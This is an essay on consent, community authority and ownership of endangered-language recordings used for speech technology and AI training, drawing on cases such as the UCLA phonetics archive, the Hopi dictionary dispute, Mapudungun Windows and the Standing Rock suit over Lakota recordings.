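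Many linguists play a recording back to the speakers and ask for consent to that recording alone, because people can decide better once they know what is on it. In *Access and Accessibility at ELAR*, an account of the Endangered Languages Archive in London, David Nathan explains that as a language is used less in public, people use it more for private, local and secret matters. Documentary linguists value spontaneous talk most, so they are likely to record things that could embarrass or harm the speakers. PARADISEC's *Open access and intimate fieldwork* reports a discussion among fieldworkers in which one linguist said that a community was happy to put word lists and narratives online, but not conversations or recordings of children. This is inconvenient for developers, because a speech recogniser needs varied, natural speech and word lists contain very little of it.

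Linguists ask for consent again on later visits, when they have a clearer idea of what they will publish. Robinson thinks that agreeing at the outset to make everything public is very different from agreeing after seeing the results. Later visits also give the linguist a chance to raise uses that did not exist at the start, including AI, if the linguist and the person recorded are both still alive and in touch.

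Speakers can also choose whether to be named. Ethics boards usually prefer anonymity, while documentary linguists like to credit everyone who took part. The London archive shows speakers' names as prominently as the depositor's. Leaving a name out gives little protection in a small community, where people recognise each other's voices. It also makes it harder to find the speaker later and ask about a new use.

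### Consent without the internet

Robinson spent a year with the Dupaningan Agta, on the north-eastern coast of Luzon in the Philippines, to write a grammar of their language, which then had about 1,400 speakers. Most could not read. A few used mobile phones, but none had used the internet. Robinson told them the project was a dictionary, since most of them knew what that was, and asked each person whether it was all right to share the recording "with my companions". They always agreed and took little interest in the question.

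Claire Bowern's 2008 fieldwork textbook argues that consent means nothing if people do not know what they are agreeing to, and that someone who has never used the internet cannot agree to publication there. By that standard, Robinson could not put the material online. Robinson answers that keeping it offline is also a decision made for the Agta, and just as paternalistic as assuming that they would approve. They had been pleased that others would learn about their language. Linguists also apply Bowern's standard inconsistently. Few speakers know what a relative clause is, yet linguists accept their consent to a grammar that describes relative clauses. Hospital patients often misunderstand the treatment they consent to. Requiring full understanding would mean treating most adults as unable to consent.

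Robinson concludes that linguists must explain as well as they can, keep the discussion going and respect the answer, even if they doubt that the speaker fully understood. A linguist can ask who may see a recording and offer choices such as nobody, the family, the community or everyone. If the answer is everyone, publishing online should be acceptable. Robinson regretted not asking the Agta this way. Showing speakers a mock-up of the web page on a laptop would also help. Robinson limits the argument to outsiders who work with non-literate people in remote places and whose hosts place few restrictions on their language.

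Some fieldworkers disagreed. Linguists who met in a Melbourne pub in 2014 thought it was not always possible to get informed consent to unrestricted internet access, particularly from older speakers and in places with no connection. Robinson's practice had also changed by September 2010, after fieldwork in Indonesia. In *Informed consent in the jungle*, Robinson (2010) reported discussing plans only broadly with new people, because a checklist at a first meeting intimidated them, and admitted that this was "not quite in line" with the earlier paper.

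The weakest part of the argument is its comparison between not understanding the internet and not understanding relative clauses. A speaker loses nothing by not knowing what a relative clause is, but one who does not know how the internet works may not expect an employer in Manila to hear her gossip. Withholding a recording and publishing it are both paternalistic choices, but withholding is easier to reverse, because a linguist can publish a recording later but cannot reliably retract it once it is public. These objections matter a great deal for private conversations, though very little for word lists.

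Robinson's question about who may see a recording is better than the analogy, because people can answer it without understanding the technology. But it does not cover training. Someone who answers "everyone" has agreed to who may listen, but not to what listeners may make from the recording. This gap already affects Agta material. TLCMap (2023), an online map of cultural records, includes word lists that Robinson collected in 2006 from a camp of relocated Agta. The lists are in PARADISEC and open to anyone who accepts the archive's conditions. The people who said those words had presumably agreed that Robinson's companions could hear them. They may well not mind a program learning from their words, but nobody had reason to ask them in 2006.

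### Tapes without consent records

The problem is worse when no record remains of the original conversation about consent. Phoneticians connected with the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) recorded speakers of hundreds of languages over several decades up to the 1990s, largely to study speech sounds. Between 2006 and 2009 the university put recordings in 314 languages online as the UCLA Phonetics Lab Archive, under a licence that forbids commercial use. In 2021 a team connected with Carnegie Mellon University cut recordings in 95 of these languages into single words with transcriptions for speech recognition. Chodroff, Pažon and colleagues (2024), in *Phonetic Segmentation of the UCLA Phonetics Lab Archive*, corrected these clips and marked where each sound begins and ends.

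Chodroff and colleagues cite no consent records. They "entrusted the original collectors with having collected speaker consent" and assumed that the collectors knew each community's norms about recording. They promise to honour removal requests from speakers, descendants or communities. Ian Maddieson, one of the original phoneticians, told them that some speakers had asked for credit, but most recordings carry no name.

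Nobody can now say whether these speakers' agreement covered training. The strongest argument that it did is that they knew a visiting scholar was recording their words so that other scholars could study the sounds, and a program that learns to tell those sounds apart continues that study. The corrected set has one speaker per language and a median of 49 clips for each, all single words, with no gossip or family history. Refusing to use such recordings also has a drawback. O'Meara and Good, in *Ethical issues in legacy language resources*, call recordings "orphan" works when nobody can any longer speak for the people with a stake in them, and think it crucial that such works not go unused for that reason.

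Speakers agreed, at most, to what the collector described to them, and most collectors could not have mentioned a website or a speech recogniser. The lack of a recorded objection is weak evidence of consent, as Good shows with the texts that the linguist Mary Haas collected in Mvskoke, a Native American language of Oklahoma and Florida. The archived texts carried no warnings. When Pamela Innes prepared some of them for publication, Mvskoke consultants told her that certain narratives were unsuitable for some audiences, and that two were dangerous to read or hear without the right background. Work on those two stopped at once. An offer to remove recordings would not have prevented this, because it helps only people who know that the dataset exists.

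Chodroff and colleagues say their work does not worsen any ethical concern about the archive. This is hard to accept, because they cut and aligned the recordings to make them easier to use and recommend the result for speech technology. There is a good argument that training on these word lists does little harm, but it does not show that anyone consented. People who publish such data should say that they do not know whether the speakers consented.

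O'Meara and Good think linguists should go back to speakers who are still alive and ask for their consent. Several linguists told O'Meara and Good that they would rather keep quiet than upset a workable arrangement, since a speaker might restrict even the linguist's own access to the tapes. But the questions become much harder to answer after the linguist dies. Other linguists try to ask but can reach only some of the speakers. One linguist, writing on the PARADISEC website about Papua New Guinea, expected to contact only people with good English, though others on the tapes would have needed a form in their own language.

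Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026), in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, used commercial services to transcribe English-language interviews from Skagway, Alaska. The interviewer had recorded them in the 1970s and 1980s without consent agreements, and the team believes that everyone interviewed has died. The interviewer, who owns the tapes, gave spoken permission for OpenAI and Google to process them on terms that bar the companies from training on them. No ethics board reviewed the project, and the permission came from the interviewer, not from the people interviewed. Still, the project shows that a collector can ask for permission to transcribe a recording with a model separately from permission to train a model on it.

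### "For research and education"

Many speakers have consented to uses described by a phrase like "research and education". Ikema, a language of the Miyako Islands in southern Japan with about 1,300 speakers, is a close example. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages*, Taguchi, Takubo and Chiang (2026) built a speech recogniser from 6.3 hours of recordings, most of them of one man. The recordings came from nearly twenty years of fieldwork, a spoken dictionary and audiobooks. They write that all speakers gave informed consent and that the recordings are "used strictly for research and documentation purposes".

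Training this recogniser clearly fits those words. University researchers made it to speed up transcription, and two people who transcribed halves of the same five-minute recording worked about a fifth faster when they started from its drafts. A speaker who wanted the language written down would probably welcome that. Teachers might also use a recogniser to make lessons. Thieberger and Musgrave's point about unforeseen uses supports this reading too, since a phrase as general as "research" is of little use if it covers only methods that existed when someone signed it. Meta could even call its Bible-trained models research, because it published a scientific paper about them and released them for non-commercial use.

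The objection is that speakers who agreed to research were thinking of researchers. Thieberger and Musgrave describe uses ranging from restricted archiving through academic analysis and public access to commercial exploitation, and agreement to one does not imply agreement to the next. Taguchi and colleagues announce that their dataset and model are publicly available, yet in their ethics statement they promise to consult the community before any future public release of the dataset. They may already have consulted it, but they do not report doing so. Once the files are public, keeping them "strictly for research" depends on everyone who downloads them. A company could put the recogniser in a product or make an artificial voice from the man's recordings.

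The phrase therefore covers training and testing a recogniser within a research project, and probably sharing it with other researchers who accept the same limit. It does not cover an unrestricted release of the recordings or the weights. A developer who wants to do more than the phrase covers has to ask for consent again. That may be easy here because the fieldwork is recent and the linguists still work with the community.

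### "AI training" and a synthetic voice

Suppose a woman records two hours of stories for a new dataset and signs a form that permits "AI training", thinking the recordings will help computers understand her language. A year later a neighbour plays her an app that reads the weather forecast in her voice.

A developer could argue that she consented to this. Speech synthesisers are an ordinary result of AI training, and Meta had already made them for more than a thousand languages. She knew that software would learn from her recordings, and nobody can list every product in advance. Robinson's argument also supports the developer. An adult who agrees without mastering the details has still decided for herself, and it would be condescending to overrule her because she did not understand. She may even have wanted to contribute to the future of her language without specifying how.

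But the form named a technique without explaining what it would do to her. The recordings contain what she chose to say, while a synthetic voice can say things she never said and would not say, and can go on speaking after her death. Not knowing how a neural network works would matter as little as not knowing what a relative clause is, but not knowing that a machine may speak as her is much more serious, because it concerns her reputation and her relations with her neighbours.

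The UCLA phoneticians could not have warned their speakers about voice cloning, but anyone who collects speech for AI now can, so the developer does not have their excuse. If the developer foresaw the outcome and did not mention it, the consent fails for lack of disclosure, whatever the speaker understood. Even an honest intention to build only a recogniser does not excuse the omission if the developer plans to publish the recordings, since someone else can use them to copy the voice.

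Explaining AI uses of a recording should be easier than explaining the internet was to the Agta. Musgrave and Thieberger note in *Hypothetically Speaking* that mobile phones have made it simpler to explain an online archive, and a phone can play an artificial voice too. Like Robinson, who used a mock-up, the collector could give a demonstration by playing an imitation of the collector's own voice saying something the collector never said, and then ask the speaker whether anyone may make a computer talk like her. She might allow a program that writes down her language but refuse one that speaks in her voice, or allow the voice only for a children's dictionary. The collector also needs to ask how long each permission lasts, what should happen after her death, and what should happen to any model already trained on her recordings.

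## Who can consent on behalf of a language community

A speaker's voice is her own, so she can refuse to let a machine copy it, but the stories she tells may not belong to her. In many societies a story or song belongs to a family or clan, and a person may be allowed to perform it but not to give it away. Tlingit clans in south-east Alaska, for example, own particular songs, stories and crests. A Tlingit elder can validly agree to sing for a linguist and still have no right to license the song.

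Word lists and ordinary conversation are harder cases because no clan owns everyday words. Still, some communities regard the whole language as their common heritage and hold that no single speaker can give it to outsiders. AI training strengthens their argument, because a model trained on a few people's speech also works on everyone else's. Taguchi and colleagues trained their Ikema recogniser mostly on one man's speech, but anyone can run it on recordings of his neighbours, even if it makes more mistakes with them. A speaker who refuses to take part cannot stop such a program from transcribing her phone calls, whereas in some places people used to have a little privacy because officials did not understand their language.

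### Free, prior and informed consent

Free, prior and informed consent is an Indigenous people's collective right to agree to or refuse an action that affects them before it happens. "Free" and "informed" mean much the same as they do when one speaker consents to one recording. "Prior" means that the request comes before the work begins and leaves time for discussion. The biggest difference from individual consent is that the people decide as a whole, through representatives they have chosen in their own way.

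The usual source for requiring a community's consent is the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. Under Article 19, states should consult Indigenous peoples through their own institutions in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. Article 31 recognises their right to control their cultural heritage, including oral traditions, and Article 11 requires redress for cultural and intellectual property taken without consent. No article mentions recordings or datasets, so applying the Declaration to a speech collection means reasoning from these general provisions. The Declaration is not a treaty, and its duties fall mainly on states, so a company that scrapes the web can ignore it more easily than a government project can.

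Governments and Indigenous peoples disagree about whether the right amounts to a veto. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against the Declaration, partly because they feared it gave Indigenous peoples a veto. All four later endorsed it, but the United States said in 2010 that it understood the provisions to require meaningful consultation with tribal leaders, "but not necessarily the agreement of those leaders". In 2009 James Anaya, then the UN special rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous peoples, saw no general veto but a strong presumption against going ahead without consent where a measure would significantly and directly affect a people's life or land. Many Indigenous advocates answer that asking for consent is pointless if the people cannot refuse.

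The usual argument against a veto, that a small group could block a dam or a law the whole country needs, is much weaker for language data. If a community refuses, the developer loses a dataset and other speakers of the language may lose a tool they wanted, but the rest of the country loses nothing. The argument over a veto is therefore mainly within the community.

In the magazine *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2026), Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park ask AI developers to seek this consent throughout a system's life, from design to revision, and to ask "who has the power to say no". They do not explain how a developer would identify who has that power.

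### Whom to ask

Developers can most easily find out whom to ask for consent when a people has a recognised government. The Hopi Tribe in Arizona, for example, has an elected council and an office for cultural matters, so anyone who wants to use Hopi recordings knows whom to contact.

Elsewhere, an organisation devoted to the language may consent on the community's behalf, though it may have no legal authority over other speakers or outsiders. The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre runs the programme that reconstructed palawa kani from records of Tasmania's original languages. In 2012 it asked Wikipedia to remove its article on palawa kani, claiming to own the rights to the language. The Verge's *Who owns a language* reports that Wikipedia refused, arguing that removal would chill free speech and harm research.

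Several rival bodies claim to speak for Mapudungun, the language of the Mapuche people of Chile and Argentina, and they disagree even about how to spell it. *Hybrid Neural-LLM Pipeline for Morphological Glossing in Endangered Language Documentation* (Liang, Mawkanuli and Levow, 2026) reports that Tuvan has about 280,000 speakers in Russia, Mongolia and China. No single authority covers all three countries.

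Some languages may have no organization that can consent on their speakers' behalf. Rashid (2026) reports in *Oral to Web* that Rengmitcha, a language of south-eastern Bangladesh, has about six speakers, all over 60, and that their younger relatives know a few words at most. A collector could ask every speaker, which would be impossible for Hopi. But the recordings will outlast the speakers, and someone will then have to decide which descendants to ask.

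### The Hopi dictionary

The Hopi have a government, but there was still a quarrel over the Hopi dictionary. The University of Arizona started the project in 1985 under the linguist Kenneth Hill, when the number of Hopi speakers was falling. Emory Sekaquaptewa, a Hopi teacher and one of the editors, set up a board of Hopi elders to help. The University of British Columbia's catalogue entry, *Hopi Dictionary/Hopìikwa Lavàytutuveni*, lists at least fourteen contributors besides the five main editors. Few AI projects today consult as thoroughly. Out of respect for Hopi religion, the editors did not explain in detail the names of the kachinas, who are Hopi spirit beings. The university kept the copyright but assigned all royalties to the Hopi Foundation, an educational charity.

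The tribal government, however, had not agreed to the project. In 1997, when the dictionary was printed but not yet bound, Leigh Kuwanwisiwma, the director of the tribe's Cultural Preservation Office, wrote to Hill to complain that the project had not offered the tribe joint copyright, and that the Hopi consultants had not given sufficiently informed consent to non-Hopi people reading what they had provided. He also asked for a share of the royalties and called the $85 price excessive. The University of Arizona Press suspended production. Some Hopi objected to letting outsiders have the language at all. Stephen Cox, the director of the press, replied that copyright protects a written work and not a language, and that the press had no way to sell the book only to Hopi readers.

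In 1998 the two sides compromised. The press agreed to hand over the copyright and any unsold copies in 2008 and to sell the tribe 500 copies at half price, at a loss of nearly $10,000. The dictionary came out that May with more than 29,000 entries. A year later the office that had opposed it was selling it for $50 to enrolled members, who had to show their tribal card and could not resell it (Hopi Tribe, *Sale of the "Hopi Dictionary-Hopiikwa Lavaytutuveni"*, 1999). Hill, who was a party to the dispute, later reported that the community had come to value the book.

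The objectors who wanted a dictionary closed to outsiders did not get one, but the tribal government gained a say that the project had not originally given it. If Hill had asked the council instead of the elders, different people might have objected, because several Hopi villages have often declined to send representatives to the council. Two of them, Hotevilla and Oraibi, are on Third Mesa, whose dialect the dictionary records. The compromise also depended on a stock of printed books that the press could hold back and later hand over, which is not possible with a dataset that people have already downloaded.

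### Windows in Mapudungun

In November 2003 Microsoft signed an agreement with the Chilean government that led to a version of Windows in Mapudungun, which about 400,000 people speak. Microsoft's partners were the education ministry, a university in Temuco and CONADI, the state agency for Indigenous development. Chile's president appoints the Indigenous members of CONADI's governing council from candidates that communities nominate. According to Microsoft, Mapuche speakers were working with linguists to translate 150,000 terms (Zapata, 2006, *Microsoft y Google tras un mercado originario*).

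The objections came from traditional leaders who had not been part of the agreement. In August 2005 a group of them met in Temuco and wrote to Bill Gates. The Mapuche Documentation Center's *Mapuche letter to Bill Gates (Microsoft)* (2005) has seven signatories, most of them lonkos, the heads of Mapuche communities. They accepted that the agreement was well meant, but complained of "a lack of respect, participation and consultation" and of "intellectual piracy". The UN Declaration did not yet exist, so they relied on a 1995 UN report that called for traditional owners' free and informed consent before anyone recorded or used their heritage. They asked for talks, but according to OhmyNews, Gates did not reply.

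The leaders also objected to the alphabet. CONADI had adopted a single spelling system, Azümchefe, in 2003. Aucán Huilcamán, leader of the Council of All Lands, preferred an older one, Ranguileo, and a researcher at another Temuco university thought Azümchefe misrepresented the sounds of the language. By using one alphabet in Windows, Microsoft took a side in an argument that the Mapuche had not settled. But according to Notife's *El líder de los mapuches no quiere que Windows sea traducido*, Eliseo Cañulef, a linguist who worked on the translation materials, thought such software was useful to the Mapuche and would have left the choice of a single standard to later generations.

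Magdalena Doyle (2009), in *Políticas tecnológicas y diversidad cultural*, also objects that anyone who wanted the program would have to pay Microsoft for a licence. This is partly right. Zapata expected the Mapudungun interface to be a free download, like the Quechua one, but it would not work without a copy of Windows.

Microsoft launched the software in October 2006, and Mapuche leaders went to court. Long (2006) covered the case for Reuters in *Chilean Mapuches in language row with Microsoft*. According to Neowin's version of that report, *Chilean tribe take on Microsoft over translation*, a Temuco judge sent the case to Santiago, where another judge would decide within two weeks whether Microsoft had a case to answer. But OhmyNews reports that the Temuco appeals court admitted the case on 23 November, and that Huilcamán had also gone to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights.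 Microsoft declined to comment. Press coverage seems to have stopped there without reporting a ruling.

Huilcamán did not oppose the internet, but he wanted Mapuche speakers to decide whether their language was used there. Many people thought the complaint absurd, and PARADISEC's *When language met law* (2006) quotes a commenter who said the Mapuche were "hurting only themselves" by limiting the use of their language. A better answer to the leaders is that Microsoft and the government did involve Mapuche people, though not those who signed the letter.

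The state had chosen whom to involve, and it was not neutral between Mapuche organisations. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2024) found that a Chilean magistrate who tried a criminal case connected with the Council of All Lands in the 1990s had prejudged the Council as illegitimate and illegal. A developer who asks a government which Indigenous body to consult may be sent to the one the government prefers.

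### Two recent collections

Rashid's collection comes from a project of the Bangladesh Computer Council, a government body. It contains about 107 hours of transcribed speech in 42 language varieties. Before recording, the team held meetings in eight regions to explain the project to community leaders and members and hear their views. Every speaker gave informed consent. A second speaker of each language checked the recordings, and community members reviewed the finished data for errors and anything culturally inappropriate.

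This was more consultation than most speech datasets involve, but it was not free, prior and informed consent. People could comment at the meetings, but Rashid describes no point at which a community could have refused. The team spent about three days recording each language, then put everything on a public government website with no access restrictions. The paper's ethics statement describes this under the heading "Data sovereignty", a term that normally means the people govern the data. The team leaves community control and the right to withdraw data for "future phases", although it already plans speech recognisers and synthetic voices. Each entry records the speaker's name, which would help people find and withdraw their recordings if the project let them.

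The project has a reasonable defence. Speakers mostly translated set Bengali words and sentences or acted out everyday scenes, such as a conversation at a bus counter, so the collection probably contains few family secrets or clan stories. Open access also lets the grandchild of a Rengmitcha speaker listen without asking anyone. But the communities could have chosen openness themselves, and a later right to withdraw will not remove copies that developers have already made.

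Liang and colleagues had no community consent but released much less. They used 895 sentences of Jungar Tuvan, the variety spoken in the Altay region of Xinjiang in China, from fieldwork between 1987 and 1995. They wanted to speed up glossing, or labelling each part of a word with its meaning or grammatical function. They trained a small model on 760 of the sentences, then prompted large language models to correct its labels, using similar sentences from the collection as examples. The small model got 47% of the labels right, and the best combination got about 70%.

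The speakers had given informed consent under agreements that restrict sharing of the raw material. Liang and colleagues followed the agreements, consulted the fieldwork partners and released no raw data. In their ethics statement, they write, "We do not claim community-wide consent". Admitting this is better than calling a meeting community consent. However, their prompts contained sentences from the restricted collection, and they used commercial services to run language models. The ethics statement does not discuss whether agreements from that period allow a linguist to send sentences to a company's server.

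It is hard to say who could have consented for the community. Chinese officials classify Tuvans as Mongols, and the government of Tuva, in Russia, has no authority in Xinjiang. Setting up a representative group might have drawn unwelcome official attention to its members. In such a case, a researcher can read the old agreements narrowly, which would probably rule out the commercial services, and release nothing. Although nobody consulted Jungar Tuvan speakers as a group, they may well have kept more control over their recordings than the communities in Bangladesh that attended the meetings.

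### When speakers disagree

If a representative body refuses, speakers who wanted the tool may object that it had no right to refuse for them. Leaders may also care more about correct speech than about the way most people talk. Nancy Dorian wrote in 1994 that severe purism among older speakers can discourage younger ones, and gave Nahuatl in Mexico as an example. If purists decided which recordings a developer could use, they might exclude young people who mix in Spanish, and the speech recogniser would then work worst for the people most likely to use it.

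Sámi language technologists at the Arctic University of Norway, in a group where half the members are Indigenous, have faced the question of who can consent when members of a people disagree. In *Indigenous rights in, over or to research?*, Trosterud, Wiechetek and Kappfjell (2025) point out that CARE, a set of principles for Indigenous data, calls for "authority to control" but does not settle who has that authority in such cases. Some Indigenous people want to share all their language data and others none, and some expect AI to rescue their language while others expect it to destroy it.

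A majority vote may not fairly settle disagreements within a language community. Trosterud and colleagues give the example of a South Sámi nursery that has to decide whether to admit children who speak North or Lule Sámi. Admitting them would give every child company and keep teachers employed, but it would defeat the purpose if the nursery exists to revive South Sámi. The South Sámi are a small minority among the Sámi and could easily lose a vote. Trosterud and colleagues think researchers should explain the consequences and leave the decision to the people concerned. That is sound advice, but a researcher who hears two opposite answers still has to decide whether to start recording.

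One reply to the charge of gatekeeping is that if no organisation can refuse on a community's behalf, the developer still chooses whom to listen to and can keep asking until somebody agrees. Computer scientists scraped the Algonquian dictionary after Indigenous organisations had told them they were not interested.

A community body's refusal should not stop anyone from teaching the language or reading sentences for Common Voice, because people are free to share their own everyday speech. Its consent matters most for songs and stories that belong to a group, old recordings whose speakers have died, and datasets presented as representing the community. This division works less well for very small languages, where a few volunteers could supply enough speech to build a recogniser that affects everyone. In those cases, the group has a stronger claim to be consulted first.

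Delay is often the best answer to a disagreement, because publication is hard to undo. If recording is delayed, though, the speakers of Rengmitcha could die before anyone records them again. A linguist can record them now, with their individual consent, and postpone any release or training until their families and neighbours have decided.

### Minorities without Indigenous status

Free, prior and informed consent is a right of Indigenous peoples, so speakers of many minority languages do not have it. Rashid's collection includes Dhakaiya Urdu, the language of an old Urdu-speaking community in Dhaka, alongside the languages of hill peoples. Urdu speakers in Dhaka, like Hungarian speakers in Romania, are a linguistic minority but not an Indigenous people. The UN's 1992 declaration on minorities recognises the right of people in minority groups to use their language and take part in decisions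 that affect them, but does not give the group a right to refuse. Governments also disagree about who is Indigenous. Bangladesh has resisted using the term for its minorities, and Russian law reserves its main Indigenous category for peoples of fewer than 50,000, which excludes most Tuvans.

Some defend the narrow scope of the right because it rests on the self-determination of peoples whom states colonised, and extending it to every minority could weaken it. Hungarian speakers in Romania, for example, have their own politicians and a neighbouring state that takes an interest in them.

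But many of the reasons for asking a community have nothing to do with colonisation. Cloned voices and bad machine-written text could harm Manx speakers as easily as Cree speakers. Developers can consult a community even if the law does not require it. Rashid's team held meetings at all its sites before collecting data, whether or not the speakers counted as Indigenous. Unlike Indigenous speakers, though, Urdu speakers in Dhaka cannot cite the Declaration if the next developer skips the meeting.

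## Who owns language data

Consent to a recording does not decide who owns it, and people use the word "own" for different things. For example, a grandmother might tell a linguist, in her own language, how her clan came to live in a valley. Someone might claim to own the language, so that outsiders need permission to use its words. Someone owns the recording and the transcript, and can copy, sell or withhold them. The clan may own the knowledge in the story, including its ancestors' names, and the right to tell it. Somebody may also be the story's custodian, with a duty to keep it accurate, teach it to the right people and keep it from the wrong ones. A custodian cannot sell that role, because it comes from birth or appointment and exists to serve others.

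Many Indigenous people who say that language data is theirs mean that they are its custodians. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), the Māori technologist Amber Craig describes data as a living taonga (treasure) that people should steward, not own. Such a steward is called a kaitiaki, roughly "guardian". UBC Indigenous Initiatives' *AI Reflections* describes Indigenous data as both collectively owned and stewarded, and calls this a poor fit with copyright. Craig also wants Māori to host the data on their own land and keep its value from going to overseas companies, so stewardship in her sense would require most of an owner's powers.

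### Who holds the rights in a field recording

Copyright protects recordings and texts as forms of expression, but not the facts, individual words or grammar they contain. Anyone may therefore learn a clan's history from a published transcript and retell it in other words.

Copyright in a field recording usually belongs to the linguist, not the speaker. The Australian law firm Terri Janke and Company attributes this to the rule that copyright requires a material form, and adds that the linguist's employer may own the copyright instead. An article in the Canadian magazine Policy Options complains that Canadian law also favours the person who records a story over the person who tells it.

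Copyright in recorded speech varies by country. In New Zealand and the United Kingdom, a person's own words become a literary work as soon as anybody records them, and the speaker is the author. If a grandmother makes up a story and a linguist records it, she owns the copyright in its wording and the linguist owns the copyright in the recording. In the United States, a speaker can be a joint author of a sound recording, which is one reason collectors ask for signed releases. A traditional story is harder to claim in any country because the teller did not originate it.

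Copyright also expires. *Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP) and Indigenous Data Sovereignty Guide* (Janke, Wright and Langford, 2026) describes an Elder who tells a sacred story to a linguist, who writes it down and so becomes the copyright holder. Seventy years after the linguist's death, the custodian's duty continues, but anyone may copy the text, however much that harms the community.

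Performers' rights protect speakers more than copyright does. The 1996 WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty, administered by the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, counts people who perform "expressions of folklore" as performers. It gives performers a say over who records them live and who copies the recordings. Someone who sings an old song therefore has a right in the performance even if nobody has copyright in the song. Since 2005, Australian law has generally made a live performer a co-owner of the copyright in the sound recording. But a person who reads out a word list or chats with neighbours may not count as a performer, even though this is the kind of speech that developers of speech recognisers want.

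Data protection law gives the speaker rights because the recording is about her. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a recording of an identifiable person is personal data. She can ask who holds it, object to some uses and sometimes have it erased. Stricter rules apply to data that reveal ethnic origin, as a recording in a Sámi language often would. But the regulation allows many exemptions for research. The rights also belong to individuals and generally end when they die, so neither the speaker's clan nor her grandchildren can use them.

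None of these laws protects the knowledge in a story, but Australian courts have occasionally protected it in other ways. In 1976, members of the Pitjantjatjara Council stopped a book by the anthropologist Charles Mountford from being sold in the Northern Territory, because men had told him some of its contents in confidence decades earlier. In a 1998 case over a painting by the Ganalbingu artist Johnny Bulun Bulun, the Federal Court refused to treat his clan as an owner of the copyright, but held that he owed the clan a duty not to exploit the painting in ways that broke its customary law. This duty comes close to legal recognition of custodianship, but it bound a member of the clan, and a visiting linguist or developer has no comparable relationship with the clan.

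A community that wants the copyright usually has to get it from the linguist. Janke and Broughton (2019) advise Indigenous language centres to require linguists to assign them copyright in writing. If this wasn't done at the time, the community may have to buy it. In 2000, St. Thomas University in Canada and three Maliseet communities bought nearly 40 reels of tape from a collector, on condition that the copyright went to the storytellers' families. According to Policy Options, the families were helping to edit and publish nearly 5,000 pages of the stories.

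### The Lakota recordings

The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, whose reservation is in North and South Dakota, is suing the Lakota Language Consortium over recordings of the tribe's elders that the tribe does not own. The consortium is a non-profit that publishes a dictionary, children's books and apps. Two non-Native people, Jan Ullrich and Wilhelm Meya, founded it, though most of its board members are now Native.

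Ullrich began working with Delores Taken Alive, a fluent speaker from Standing Rock, in 2005. After she died in 2020, her grandson Ray Taken Alive, a Lakota teacher, asked for the recordings of her. According to his account in Schafer's *Standing Rock to sue to gain Lakota language materials* (2024), Ullrich replied that he could not share them without a grant. Taken Alive then posted daily lessons on Facebook, using what his grandmother had taught him, and received a notice accusing him of copyright infringement.

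The Tribe at first welcomed the Consortium's work, but in May 2022 its council banned the organisation and both founders from the reservation. In 2023 the Consortium's leaders filed an ethics complaint with South Dakota education officials against Taken Alive and his wife, a school principal. Both could have lost their teaching licences, but the officials ruled in their favour. Nine tribes had written in support of the couple, but the Oglala Sioux Tribe, where the Consortium works with three schools, had not. In October 2024 the Standing Rock council voted to sue.

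The Tribe is suing the Lakota Language Consortium in tribal court. Six counts allege breach of contract, and the seventh relies on the Tribe's 2015 Cultural Resource Code, which bans the sale or purchase of cultural resources on the reservation and defines them to include "intangible resources that represent the Lakota/Dakota language". In its *Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the Consortium argues that the contract claims fall outside the Tribe's six-year time limit, that the code cannot apply to anything before 2015, and that the speakers sold their own property, as tribal members do when they record songs or dub films. The Tribe says the time limit does not bind a sovereign.

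The Tribe's complaint mentions payments to speakers of up to $50 an hour. Ten speakers, including Lyle Noisy Hawk in 2007, signed releases with the same wording. The releases give the Consortium "unrestricted permission" to copyright, use or publish the recordings in all current or future formats, even "distorted in form". A lawyer could read that as permission to train a speech model or build a synthetic voice, though it is very unlikely that anyone had either in mind in 2007.

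The Consortium's strongest point is that, on the Tribe's reading, an elder would need the council's permission to sell a story she had written herself. But the Consortium's own reading is too narrow. It would limit the code to works the Tribe already owns by some other means, such as purchase or donation, so the council's express mention of language and oral history would add very little. The court could instead distinguish between a member who sells her own story and a publisher who buys many members' stories and then controls the teaching materials. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

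The Consortium is right to say that it has not copyrighted the Lakota language. *Speaking Authorship*, a student article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues that this matters less than it seems. The article says the Consortium registered the copyrights solely in its own name, so tribal members have to ask its permission to use even recordings of their own families. If few fluent speakers remain, whoever owns the main teaching materials has much of the power that an owner of the language would have.

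The article's remedy is for Congress to presume that a tribe is a joint author of materials that outsiders make about its language. Under American law, each joint owner may license a work non-exclusively without the other's agreement, as long as they share the profits. Standing Rock could therefore copy the dictionary for its schools, but it could not stop the Consortium from licensing the dictionary to an AI developer. The Tribe can also use the 12 recordings that the Consortium sent it in October 2022 with a permanent, royalty-free licence, but the Consortium's motion does not indicate that the Consortium gave up its own right to license them to others.

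### palawa kani and the claim to own a language

In 2012 the Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre claimed ownership of a language, palawa kani, when it asked Wikipedia to remove its article on it. British colonisation had wiped out between six and twelve Tasmanian languages, and the Centre's programme created palawa kani by combining surviving words from as many of them as possible. The claim was about as strong as a claim to own a language can be, because identifiable people chose the forms of palawa kani, unlike those of English. Even so, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, replied that copyright "cannot be used to stop people from using an entire language", as quoted in Language Magazine's *Wikipedia Rejects Copyright Claims to palawa kani*.

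The Foundation's answer is legally sound, but it does not address all of the Centre's complaints. The programme's coordinator, Annie Reynolds, told Global Voices that most of the article was wrong and that some of it came from the programme's own materials without permission (*The Internet Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Revitalizing Tasmania's Aboriginal Language*, 2017). Copyright can protect a passage copied from a teaching booklet. The Centre might have done better if it had asked for only those passages to be removed.

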